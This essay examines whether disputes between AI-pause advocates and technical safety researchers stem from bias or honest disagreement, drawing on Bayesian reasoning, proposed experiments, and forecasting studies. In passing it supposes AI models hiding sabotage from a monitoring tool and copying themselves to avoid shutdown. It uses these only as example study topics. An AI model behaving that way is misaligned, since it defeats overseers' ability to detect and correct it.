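Suppose Dana thinks there is an 80% chance that a new technique for monitoring AI models works, while Eli puts the chance at 20%. They read about an experiment in which the technique caught most of the models that were trying to hide sabotage. Both agree that the chance of this result was 60% if the technique works and 20% if it doesn't, so the result is three times as likely if the technique works.

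Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds. Dana's 80% means odds of 4 to 1 that the technique works, and Eli's 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Each should multiply those odds by three:

Dana: 4/1 × 3 = 12/1, a probability of 12/13, or about 92%

Eli: 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%

Dana still thinks the technique probably works and Eli still thinks it probably doesn't, but neither has made a mistake. Both gave the evidence the same weight, so Dana's smaller shift, 12 points compared with Eli's 23, doesn't show that she is stubborn. If another independent experiment came out equally well, Dana would reach 97% and Eli 69%, so shared evidence can bring them together, though it may take more than one paper.

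Kahan makes the same point in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, where he rejects studies that infer bias just because people didn't change their minds or partisans didn't converge. People may also differ over which evidence to trust. If Eli distrusts the company that ran the experiment and treats the result as only 1.5 times more likely if the technique works than if it doesn't, he should move to 27%. His distrust may be prejudice, or he may know something about the company. *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, a review by Druckman and McGrath, concludes that research on climate opinions has this problem, because the findings are equally consistent with people rejecting unwelcome facts and with people wanting the truth but disagreeing about what is credible.

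In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) tested for political bias in a way that ruled out prior beliefs as the explanation. He asked people for a figure that they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then saw a message saying the true answer was higher or lower, and judged whether its source was reliable. Since they had thought both answers equally likely, neither message should have seemed more suspicious. But people trusted the message more when it suited their politics, on subjects including immigration, crime and climate change.

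Researchers could ask both AI camps to guess how many of 100 sabotage attempts a monitoring tool caught, or how many of 100 hidden data centres inspectors found. The method needs a question with a known numerical answer, so it can't test opinions about whether a treaty would hold in 2035.

### Six tests and their predictions

| Test | What distortion predicts | What honest disagreement predicts |
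|---|---|---|
| Credit the same study to a friendly or a rival group | People find more faults in it under the rival's name | People find the same faults, though they may trust one group more |
| Have people rate the methods before or after they learn the result | An unwelcome result lowers the ratings | Ratings of visible features, such as sample size, stay the same |
| Vary the chance that a pause holds or a technique works | Support barely changes, or people find new objections | Support rises with the chance of success |
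| Compare answers to logically separate questions | Answers line up by faction | Answers line up only where they share evidence or one bears on another |
| Check old forecasts | Confidence survives repeated failures | Confidence falls in proportion to the failures |
| Have someone ask about a trade-off | She loses standing whatever she concludes | People judge her by her reasons and proposals |

### The same study under another name

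Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, tested whether a source's name affected how 2,425 economists in 19 countries judged a statement. The economists rated their agreement with 15 statements on topics such as globalisation and intellectual property. For each statement, the researchers randomly named a mainstream economist as the source, named a less mainstream one, or gave no source. Agreement was 0.22 standard deviations lower with the less mainstream name than with the mainstream one. Yet 82% of the economists said that people should judge a statement only by its content.

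Respect for famous names explains this drop better than hostility to a rival school does, although some individuals may still have been hostile. Agreement fell even further, by 0.35 standard deviations, when the statement had no name attached, so economists on average agreed more with a statement attributed to a less mainstream economist than with the same statement unattributed.

An AI version of the experiment should therefore credit the same study to friendly and rival groups of equal standing, and include a copy with no name. Researchers might credit a study of treaty inspections to a campaign group in one copy and to an AI company in another, and do the same with a study of a monitoring tool. As Tappin and colleagues argue, a reader may have good reason to trust the rival's copy less. That would not justify calling a sample of 20 models too small only when the rival's name is on the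 paper.

AI researchers seem to pay attention to labels. In *An Open Review of OpenReview*, Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020) studied submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, from 2017 to 2020. They found signs of strong institutional bias in decisions, even after controlling for paper quality. In *Prior and Prejudice* (2020), an experiment with 19 machine-learning papers, novice reviewers were biased against papers labelled as resubmissions, although an earlier rejection is some evidence that a paper is weak.

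The finding about institutions may also be partly due to measurement error. If a famous laboratory writes better papers and researchers measure quality imperfectly, some of the real difference in quality will look like favouritism. In *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019) showed that such errors could make the statistical test in a well-known peer-review experiment indicate a bias that didn't exist. They also warn about letting reviewers who can see authors' names choose which papers to review. Both problems are easier to avoid if researchers assign the papers and the names at random.

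### Rating the methods before the result

Mahoney's reviewers rated identical methods lower when they disliked the results, but Koehler pointed out that a surprising result is itself some evidence of an error. The example of Dana and Eli shows how much a surprising result can reasonably increase suspicion of an error. Suppose both think there is a 30% chance that the experiment has a hidden flaw, such as leaked test answers. A flawed experiment would give a good result 80% of the time, whether or not the technique works.

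Dana expects a sound experiment to give a good result 52% of the time (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20%), while Eli expects this only 28% of the time. When the result is good, by Bayes' rule, the chance of a flaw is about 40% for Dana and 55% for Eli. He now has more reason than she does to doubt the experiment's quality, although they agreed about it beforehand and neither is biased.

If people rate a study's methods before learning its result, their ratings can't depend on whether the result favours a technique they like. Researchers can then compare these ratings with those of similar people who already know the result. The questions should be about features anyone can see in the paper, such as a sample of 20 models. A good result may make a hidden leak more likely, but it doesn't change the sample size.

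*Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) used this design in four experiments with 4,010 people. In one, Americans read about a study that compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring states, one with capital punishment and one without. Half rated the study's methods before learning that its result favoured capital punishment, and half rated them afterwards. Among people who knew the result, those whose prior support for capital punishment was one standard deviation higher rated the methods about half a standard deviation higher. Prior support made practically no difference among people who didn't know the result.

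When Celniker repeated the experiment with about 900 people, those who started with low support for capital punishment rated the methods 1.1 points lower on a seven-point scale when they knew the result. Strong supporters gave about the same ratings either way. The bias was mainly in marking down unwelcome research, so a test that used only welcome results could miss it.

Some psychologists object that confident people may reasonably think less of a study that contradicts them. Celniker replies that a study's result has no bearing on whether its sample is large enough. He is right, but his quality score also included a question about how valid the results would be, which a hidden flaw would affect. The answers to his questions were correlated, so dislike of the result probably also affected answers about visible features such as sample size, though some of the gap in ratings may still reflect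 reasonable doubt.

*Of preferences and priors*, a later article on the same experiments, reports that what people wanted and what they already believed each biased their ratings. In the repeat experiment, among people who knew the result, prior support affected the ratings nearly twice as much in those with strong moral convictions about capital punishment as in those with weak ones. But the formal test of whether conviction increased the bias was inconclusive, so this difference is a reason to measure moral conviction in AI researchers and not yet evidence about them.

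AI researchers also judge quality partly by whether they like the outcome. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) asked authors at NeurIPS 2022, another leading machine-learning conference, to rate the reviews of their own papers. Authors gave higher ratings to reviews that recommended acceptance, even after the analysis controlled for review length and quality. But they had a personal stake, and an author who knows her paper is sound has some reason to doubt a reviewer who rejects it.

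People are unlikely to apply this safeguard to themselves. Celniker cites a study in which people thought they should avoid seeing information that might bias them, but very few did so when they had the chance. Journal editors or conference organisers would probably have to withhold the results from reviewers, though in a field as small as AI safety, some reviewers will have heard them already.

### Changing the chance of success

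Advocates of a slowdown could say how strongly they would support a pause if it had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of holding. Technical researchers could answer the same question about a safety technique with different chances of working. Someone who cares about outcomes should generally become more supportive as the chance rises.

However, a simple yes-or-no question can make such a person look rigid. Suppose a pause would cost C whether or not it held, and would bring a benefit B if it did. If p is the chance that it holds, someone who weighs outcomes supports the pause when

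p × B > C

A pause advocate who thinks the benefit of a pause is 50 times as large as its downsides will support any pause with more than a 2% chance of holding. She will say yes at 10%, 50% and 90%, and so will someone who follows a rule of supporting every pause whatever the odds. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to ask about a 1% chance too, or ask how much each person would give up for each pause. A technical researcher who thinks a line of work takes few resources and does no harm could look equally rigid.

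People may also refuse to accept the stated chance, as many opponents of modified crops apparently did when psychologists asked them to imagine that the crops were safe. Support can also depend on other things. In Celniker's repeat experiment, people who had rated the methods first became more convinced that capital punishment deters crime, by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale, but their support for it rose by only 0.14 points. Someone who opposes executions because courts convict innocent people has no reason to change her mind if executions deter murder.

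It is more suspicious if a person changes her reasons to protect her answer than if her support never changes, because unchanging support may come from a moral rule. Suppose a technical researcher says he opposes a pause only because rivals would cheat. When told to assume a 90% chance that they would comply, he decides that a pause would achieve nothing anyway. An advocate of a slowdown might say she opposes a monitoring technique only because it doesn't work, then find a new objection when told to assume that it does.

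### Opinions that come in bundles

How hard alignment is, whether China would keep a treaty and whether a particular experiment used enough models are separate questions. If knowing someone's faction lets you predict her answers to all three, she may be taking them from the group.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found two sets of beliefs among 111 AI experts. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, others as an agent that people may be unable to control. Experts who wanted artificial general intelligence soon rated their agreement with "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" at 3.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it built.

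But these beliefs depend on each other. If you expect AI to remain a tool without goals of its own, you have good reason to think you can turn it off and little reason to delay it. The view that some AIs may deserve moral concern has less to do with whether people can control them, and it correlated only minimally with the other beliefs, so the experts weren't simply giving one side's answer to everything. Field also compared people who worry about AI with people who don't, whereas advocates of a slowdown and technical safety researchers mostly agree that there is a danger.

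Beliefs can also line up because of who joins each camp. Imagine 1,000 people, half of whom think alignment is very hard. Half of those who think so and half of those who don't also think a treaty could work, so the two beliefs are unrelated. The 250 people who hold both beliefs join the slowdown camp, the 250 who hold neither join the technical camp, and the other 500 take up different work. A survey of only the two camps would find a perfect match between the beliefs, even though nobody copied anyone's opinion. A fair test would have to include the people who joined neither camp.

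Vague wording, a problem in the CaML polls, can create a similar pattern if each camp understands "alignment" or "pause" differently.

### Forecasts that fail

Nobody can yet check whether a treaty will prevent human extinction, but both camps also make predictions about the next few years. Suppose an advocate of a slowdown is 80% confident in her general view of AI, which implies a 70% chance of a major AI disaster within two years. The rival view implies a 20% chance. Two years then pass without a disaster.

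Her view gave this outcome a 30% chance and the rival view gave it 80%, so she should multiply her odds by 3/8. That lowers her odds from 4:1 to 1.5:1 and her confidence from 80% to 60%. If another independent forecast with the same chances also fails, her confidence should fall to 36%. The same arithmetic applies to a technical researcher who gave a 70% chance that interpretability tools would reliably detect deception by now.

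One failure shouldn't make either of them give up, but if their confidence stays at 80% after several, their judgement is more likely to be distorted. An excuse is more convincing if they gave it before the failure. For example, the advocate might have said that her forecast assumed no new safety rules, and governments may then have introduced some, perhaps because of warnings like hers.

Definitions can also make failure hard to judge. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports that 22% of those who answered before the 2026 summit gave at least a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. The organisers defined this as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual ones, and some respondents said they would expect it sooner if the question covered only computer work. If AI can do every office job in 2030 but not manual jobs, the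 people who gave those forecasts could fairly say they were mostly right. Even if there is no such AI at all, someone who gave it a 50% chance hasn't made a clear mistake, so researchers need many forecasts from each camp to see whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

Field gave each expert one of four short readings at random. Three warned about the dangers of technology and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between the readings weren't statistically significant. Field suggests that people may be defensive. But many of the experts may already have known the arguments in the warnings, and only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text. With groups that small, the study could reliably detect only a difference of more than 0.8 standard deviations.

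### The cost of asking

The theory of taboo trade-offs predicts that people will punish someone for considering an exchange, even if she rejects it. To test this, researchers could show participants a transcript of a seminar in which a speaker asks how many months of lead would justify more capability work. In another version, she would ask how researchers measure a lead. Participants would then say whether they would invite her again or work with her.

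In a third version, the speaker asks the forbidden question and then explains that no achievable lead would be enough. If advocates of a slowdown still want to exclude her, they can't be objecting to her conclusion. For a technical audience, she could ask how long a halt would have to last to justify giving up access to advanced models, and conclude that no realistic halt would last long enough.

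Scholars do suffer for unwelcome work in less dangerous disputes. Javdani and Chang quote the economist David Card, who found that raising the minimum wage had little effect on employment. He later stayed away from the subject partly because the work "cost me a lot of friends", some of whom thought he and his co-author were betraying economics. Card had published a finding, which may harm a scholar more than asking a question would.

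Penalties can also have reasonable causes. A speaker may lose invitations because she asks the same question at every meeting. A community that never punishes such questions may be tolerant, or its members may have learned not to ask them.

### Money, careers, knowledge and risk estimates

A clear difference between the camps might come from financial interests rather than sacred values or group loyalty. An employee with shares in an AI company gains if development continues, and a campaigner's salary may depend on donors who want a slowdown. Bias from money would need a different remedy. If money is the cause, people's views should change when they sell their shares or change employers, even if they keep the same friends. Group loyalty should instead make people favour their own camp more when colleagues can see their answers than when they answer in private.

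Researchers can't solve the problem by leaving out everyone with a financial interest, because AI companies produce so much of the influential work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 1,527 papers on generative AI from companies and 3,578 from universities. The company papers averaged about 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers, and companies' share of citations was even greater in research on safety and reliability.

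People also choose careers that suit what they already believe. Someone who thinks interpretability is promising is more likely to study it, so technical researchers would favour technical work even if their jobs had no effect on their opinions. One respondent to the summit survey thought that most AI safety fellowships act as "internship programmes for the labs". Researchers could test whether fellowships change people's views by surveying applicants when they apply and again a year later, then comparing those who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. If the two groups started out alike and later differ, the fellowship probably changed the fellows' views, though it may have done so by teaching them something.

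Expertise is hard to separate from loyalty. In Field's survey, 41% of people who knew little about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the subject well. Field thinks unfamiliarity may explain much of the scepticism about AI risk, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. The safety researchers, only about ten people, knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning. Each side may therefore know of problems that the other hasn't considered.

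Finally, people who expect very different amounts of danger should reach different conclusions about what a pause is worth. One respondent to the summit survey was comparing outcomes when they called for much more effort to go into a slowdown, despite its difficulty, because of "how fragile all the full-speed-ahead alternatives look". A fair test for bias would compare members of different camps who give similar estimates of the danger, though it could miss some bias if people took their estimates from their friends.

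### An experiment on both camps

One experiment could test both camps with the same materials. A week beforehand, participants would state which approach they favour, how likely they think each is to work and how dangerous they think AI is. They would also report their employer, any shares they own and their field of expertise. People who favour both approaches equally could be a comparison group.

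Everyone would then read about two invented studies with similar designs. In one, a monitoring tool catches models that hide sabotage. In the other, inspectors find secret training runs. The researchers should say that both studies are invented, because false results could spread quickly through a small field. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would rate the methods before learning the results, and the other half would rate them afterwards. They would rate only visible features, such as the number of models or data centres tested and whether there was a fair comparison.

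The researchers would take each person's rating of the study that favours her own side and subtract her rating of the study that favours the other side. This gap needn't be zero even among people who don't know the results, since a specialist may spot more problems in one kind of study. If knowing the results distorts people's judgement, the gap should be larger among those who know them.

The experiment should be preregistered, meaning that the researchers publish their predictions and planned analysis before they collect any data. They also need enough people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of d standard deviations, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, each group needs about

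n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations takes 2 × 7.84 / 0.09, or about 175, people per group. Testing each camp separately takes four groups, or about 700 people. Testing whether one camp is more biased than the other by 0.3 standard deviations would take about 1,400 people.

AE Studio surveyed only about 125 alignment researchers (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). Comparing two halves of a sample that size would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations or more. That might be enough if AI researchers were as biased about alignment as the general public is about politics. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) combined 51 experiments on partisan bias and found an average correlation of 0.245, equivalent to about half a standard deviation, with almost no difference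 between liberals and conservatives. But Javdani and Chang found an effect of only 0.22 standard deviations among economists. Detecting an effect that small would take about 325 people per group, so a sample of 125 would probably miss it.

The experiment could also produce evidence against distortion. The estimate for each camp would have a margin of error of about 0.21 standard deviations either way, so if people's ratings favoured their own side no more after they learned the results than before, that would rule out an effect of 0.3, though not one of 0.1. The case for distortion would weaken further if support for each approach rose and fell with its chance of success, if both camps became less confident after failed forecasts, and if people who asked about trade-offs kept their invitations.

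It would also help to add two studies from a dispute that nobody moralizes, such as which of two training methods is cheaper. If researchers were as biased towards their preferred training method as towards their own approach to AI risk, sacred values would be a poor explanation for the bias.

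## The defence from consequentialist practice

No such experiment on the two AI camps seems to exist yet, but effective altruists can point to their record. People with sacred values avoid certain comparisons, think less of anyone who makes them and resent outsiders who question those values. Effective altruists routinely make such comparisons. GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the movement, estimates how much each charity spends to save one life, and for the best charities the figure is a few thousand dollars. Many people find it offensive to put a price on a child's life. An effective altruist who read about Robert, the hospital manager deciding whether to spend $1 million on saving a sick boy, would want to know how many other patients the money could save.

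They also publish probabilities for their beliefs, pay strangers to criticise those beliefs and move money when they change their minds. At the 2026 summit, technical AI safety research came only tenth among the areas that leaders thought most needed more resources.

The defence could hold even if effective altruists are biased. In a group that admires people for comparing unlike goods, a member who refuses to compare them should lose standing. Group loyalty, which elsewhere biases how people read evidence, would then push members to weigh it properly. Rationalists have many of the same habits, and people from both networks work on both sides of the AI dispute, so the defence would apply to both sides.

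### Prizes for critics

In June 2022, *Announcing a contest* (Lizka, finm and jtm, 2022) offered $100,000 for essays that criticized the theory or work of effective altruism. The organizers received 341 entries and paid $120,000 for 31 of them. The largest prizes went to a review of GiveWell's cost estimates, a critique of an influential forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, and a new approach to the ethics of creating people. Haydn Belfield won $5,000 for an essay about clever, well-meaning people who wrongly believed they were in an arms race, a mistake he feared AI researchers would repeat.

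Mowshowitz won $1,000 for criticizing the contest itself, even though many of the judges disagreed with him. In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, he asked readers to consider which criticisms the announcement discouraged, then praised the organisers for paying for public criticism at all. A later reader counted only four winners that criticized effective altruism as a whole, rather than a method or organisation within it. That is a fair complaint about the contest's name, though finding an error in GiveWell's spreadsheet is more likely to change where money goes than criticizing the whole movement is.

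The contest did less well at rewarding criticism of the movement's own finances. One entry warned that effective altruists had a conflict of interest because they depended on their most generous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had promised them his fortune. It wasn't among the 31 entries that won prizes, though one judge recommended it to readers afterwards. Weeks later Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The essay hadn't uncovered the fraud, and the judges may have preferred other entries on their merits.

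Bankman-Fried's foundation, the Future Fund, had just announced a more demanding test. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) published the probabilities behind their AI grants and offered to pay anyone who changed them. They estimated a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of its future to artificial general intelligence (AGI) if someone built it by 2070. The fund would pay $500,000 for an essay that moved this figure to 7% or 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%, so an essay could earn as much for lowering the estimate as for raising it.

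Beckstead and colleagues thought it "really possible" that their AI work was "a misguided sideshow". They also saw why entrants might not trust them, because they had already spent tens of millions of dollars on the subject. So they arranged for a separate panel of superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) to look for deserving entries that they had passed over. This is almost the opposite of how people behave when they protect a sacred belief. The foundation collapsed along with FTX before anyone could learn whether it would have paid $1.5 million for an essay that undermined the case for its own grants.

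Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that now calls itself Coefficient Giving, ran a smaller version in 2023 and awarded $225,000 to six winners. Schukraft reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that 135 people or teams entered. The judges' estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe, if someone developed AGI by 2070, ranged from about 5% to 50%. One winning essay argued that AI systems are less than 1% likely to become deceptive by default. Another argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.

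An organiser told readers not to assume that the winning entries had changed the judges' views much, since the judges had been looking for the best challenges to what they already believed. This could be stubbornness, or the judges may have already known most of the arguments. One reader was upset that the funder seemed to be growing less worried just as the danger was becoming urgent, and wanted it to state its own view of the risk at the top of the announcement. This reaction was far milder than moral outrage, but it suggests that a funder that gives a sceptic a prize can seem to have changed sides.

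These prizes are good evidence that funders would tolerate, and even reward, challenges to their factual beliefs. They are weaker evidence about sacred values, because both AI contests were about what was likely to happen rather than what trade-offs people would accept. In the insurance experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, racial liberals accepted the offensive statistics but still refused to use them. A funder could likewise pay for arguments about the probability of extinction and still be appalled by someone who asked how much extinction risk a cure for cancer was worth.

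### The forum debate on a pause

A debate on the EA Forum in September 2023 dealt more directly with the dispute over a slowdown. In *Debate series*, West (2023) invited 11 people to discuss whether to push for a pause on AI development. They included Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an anonymous researcher from a major AI company, and Holly Elmore, who campaigned for a pause. West did not expect them to reach a consensus.

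Bensinger and Belrose argued mostly about outcomes. In *Comments on Manheim’s “What’s in a Pause?”*, Bensinger supported a long pause because "we are radically unprepared on a technical level for smarter-than-human AI". Belrose thought a pause would backfire because the least careful researchers would go to work, perhaps remotely, for companies in countries that hadn't joined, and alignment researchers would lose access to the advanced models they needed to study. Good news about alignment should make Bensinger less keen on a pause, and a reliable way to catch cheats should make Belrose less opposed.

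Commenters on West's announcement debated whether to pause now or to keep testing models and stop when a test finds danger. A supporter of a pause wrote that the two plans differ mainly in timing, since a company whose model fails a test will have to stop anyway, but he feared that it would then be too late to organise. A critic of most AI regulation replied that testing produces evidence, and that he could easily imagine results that would convince him. Elmore asked what he would do when a test came out badly. Her question matters because saying that evidence could change your mind is easier than committing to act on it.

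One participant who favoured a pause later listed what he had learned from the others. He now thought a complete moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued, but was more hopeful that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. He concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values. That supports the defence, although most participants posted an essay and said little to each other afterwards, so few had to concede anything.

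Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, made a different argument in the comments. He thought a pause campaign could get most of its power by attaching moral stigma to reckless AI development, so people who objected that a pause was impractical or illegal might be missing the point. This is a consequentialist argument for creating a taboo. The taboo could work, since shame can restrain companies that no treaty covers. But the stigma would also fall on people like Ana, who asked how long a lead would justify more capability work, and such people may be the first to notice if a pause stops being a good idea. Supporters of staying at AI companies could also use stigma, by making resignation look like desertion.

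Weighing outcomes doesn't guarantee patience with opponents either. In Scott Alexander's invented dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an opponent keeps insisting that the supporter wants America to pause alone, however often the supporter quotes campaigners who ask for a treaty. Some readers said they had met such people, and others called it a straw man that nobody could show to an opponent without insulting him. The supporter says, "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" In *Against SURA*, however, Alexander described a consensus in favour of stopping unilaterally. Opinion may have changed between the two pieces, or he may have had different people in mind.

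### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute has studied more carefully what happens when people who disagree about AI risk have to listen to each other. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind the experiments on taboo trade-offs, worked on both of its projects. The first was a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and specialists in various threats to humanity. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

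Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't had time to understand the arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were much less worried, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. They forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

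| | Worried group | Unworried group |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 31 hours | 80 hours |
| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| People who lowered their forecast | 6 | 4 |
| People who raised it | 0 | 5, plus 1 who fixed a typing error |
| Median year in which AI replaces humans as the main force in the world | 2045 | 2450 |
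| Median chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The worried group's forecast fell by five points, but the unworried group was not the main reason. Three of the six who lowered their forecasts said politicians and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after GPT-4's release. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments can't explain much of the remaining disagreement.

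The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

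They give a hypothetical example of how an informative crux works. A worried person starts at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If it happens, her forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her forecast rises to 29.7%. The two possibilities average out to where she began:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Writing down such numbers in advance makes it harder to explain away bad news later. Most of the project's questions will have answers in 2030, and anyone can then check whether the participants changed their forecasts as they said they would. That is better evidence of openness than a prize, and it doesn't depend on the two groups agreeing.

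Much of the disagreement was about how fast the world changes, and neither group's view requires a protected value. The unworried group also expected powerful AI this century, giving it a median chance of 90%, but thought humans would stay in charge for centuries afterwards. They assumed that change is usually slow and distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out.

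Group loyalty could still have played a part. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that peers pass on information, rather than that people conform. But agreement among peers is much weaker evidence if they all got their information from the same person, which can easily happen in a field as small as AI safety.

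Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a shorter account of the project, argued about which group was more likely to be biased. One thought the worried group had more to lose by changing its mind, because AI safety researchers may be among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster who moves from 0.1% to 2% gives up little. Another defended the worried group's long arguments because anyone who predicts a break with the past has more to explain. A third suggested checking whether the worried group trusts such arguments on other subjects, because trusting them only about AI would look like special pleading.

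The first results from the 2022 tournament don't settle who was right. When the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* came out, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more badly. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. But across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and the people who did well on these questions didn't hold any particular view of the long-term risks.

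Like Field's survey, the project compared people who disagree about whether AI is dangerous, rather than comparing advocates of a slowdown with technical researchers. Its forecasts date from the weeks after GPT-4 appeared, and both groups may think differently now. The project still shows that thoughtful people can spend dozens of hours on each other's arguments, understand them and disagree. So if two years of argument about a pause haven't produced agreement, that alone is no reason to suspect sacred values.

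### Larger cages or no cages

Animal advocates' choice of campaigns tests their values more directly than any forecast does. Many of them think it is wrong to farm animals at all. Abolitionists such as the law professor Gary Francione conclude that advocates should promote veganism instead of campaigning for better farms, partly because, they argue, reforms make customers comfortable buying eggs. Yet since the mid-2010s, the animal charities that effective altruists favour have put much of their effort into persuading companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

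Someone who believes farming is wrong could still choose a reform over abolition, as an invented example shows. Suppose the reform would take 10 million hens a fifth of the way from a terrible life to a good one, which is worth as much as a good life for 2 million hens. The same money spent on an abolitionist campaign has a 1% chance of sparing 100 million hens, or 1 million on average. The reform does more good, but if the campaign's chance rose to 3%, the campaign would do more. An absolute abolitionist would refuse the reform in both cases.

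This case supports the defence better than the prizes do, because the campaigners compromised on something they cared about deeply. It doesn't show that effective altruism made them willing to compromise, because people who can't bear to negotiate over cage sizes may join other groups.

Francione's worry that welfare reforms make customers comfortable resembles the fear that technical safety work gives AI companies an excuse to continue. But an advocate of a slowdown could consistently support cage-free eggs and reject a modest AI safety measure, because a hen benefits from leaving her cage even if farming never ends, whereas a slightly safer superintelligence might still kill everyone. Likewise, a technical researcher could support cage-free eggs and still reject a modest slowdown if she thought it would give a careless rival the lead.

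### Shared funders and friends

Much of this record comes from one small network. Open Philanthropy funded the 2023 exchange, and its staff recommended many of the worried participants and the background reading for the unworried ones. It had also approved $6.3 million in grants to the Forecasting Research Institute the previous December. When a movement chooses and pays its own critics, it may hear only the criticism it finds tolerable.

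In this case, though, the critics reached a conclusion that went against the funder's view. Open Philanthropy had not specifically funded the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters put the risk from AI far below the level that justified its grants. It gave the institute a further $75,000 because, in Schukraft's words, the results were "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". The unworried group also came mostly from outside effective altruism.

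The objection about recruitment is more damaging to the worried group. If 11 people have the same friends and have read the same essays, their median of 25% is much weaker evidence than the median of 11 independent opinions. Similarly, if most AI safety researchers learned about the subject from a few writers, they could share a mistake that debate among them would not reveal.

Yet a common source of money and ideas can't easily explain why the two AI camps disagree. It would be more likely to distort the beliefs they share, such as the belief that extinction is a serious possibility. To explain the dispute over a slowdown, critics would have to show that particular funders or employers favour one approach and that this changes people's opinions.

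### When rationality becomes a moral identity

People can also treat good reasoning as a sacred value. In *Moralized Rationality* (2016), psychologists Tomas Ståhl, Maarten Zaal and Linda Skitka reported eight studies of people who see relying on logic and evidence as a moral virtue, not just as personally important. These people were more inclined to want someone punished for forming beliefs irrationally, and more motivated to support a charity that fights the spread of irrational beliefs.

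Tetlock's participants reacted to taboo trade-offs in much the same way. The libertarians among them are a closer parallel, since they hardly minded the sale of body parts but were angry at people who wanted to stop it. A community that calmly puts a price on a life may have a taboo about something else. An effective altruist who would never call an opponent wicked might call him irrational and mean much the same thing.

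Openness to criticism can become part of the identity too. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who won $5,000 in the 2022 contest, described a habit he called "EA judo". When a critic shows that effective altruists have overlooked something important, they reply that correcting the mistake would make them more effective, so the critic has only strengthened the case for effective altruism. The reply is often true, and it can lead to corrections. But if no criticism can count against the movement, its members can enjoy being criticized without risking much.

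Ståhl and colleagues found that people who scored high on their scale of moralized rationality were less likely to hold common beliefs that science doesn't support. They didn't find that moralizing rationality makes people reason worse. So moralizing rationality may improve people's beliefs and still make them unfair to anyone they consider irrational.

Nobody seems to have given the scale to AI safety researchers. One test would be to show both camps the same weak argument, once in favour of a pause and once against it. Someone who holds good reasoning sacred should be just as annoyed by a weak argument from her own side. If only the other side's mistakes anger her, she is probably committed to the group rather than to good reasoning.

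### Stakes that swamp everything else

A person who weighs outcomes can sound like an absolutist when the stakes are large enough. About 8 billion people are alive, so cutting the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point saves 8 million lives on average, before counting anyone not yet born. Somebody who accepts these numbers will reject nearly every offer of money, convenience or faster economic growth in exchange for giving up that reduction, just as someone with a protected value would.

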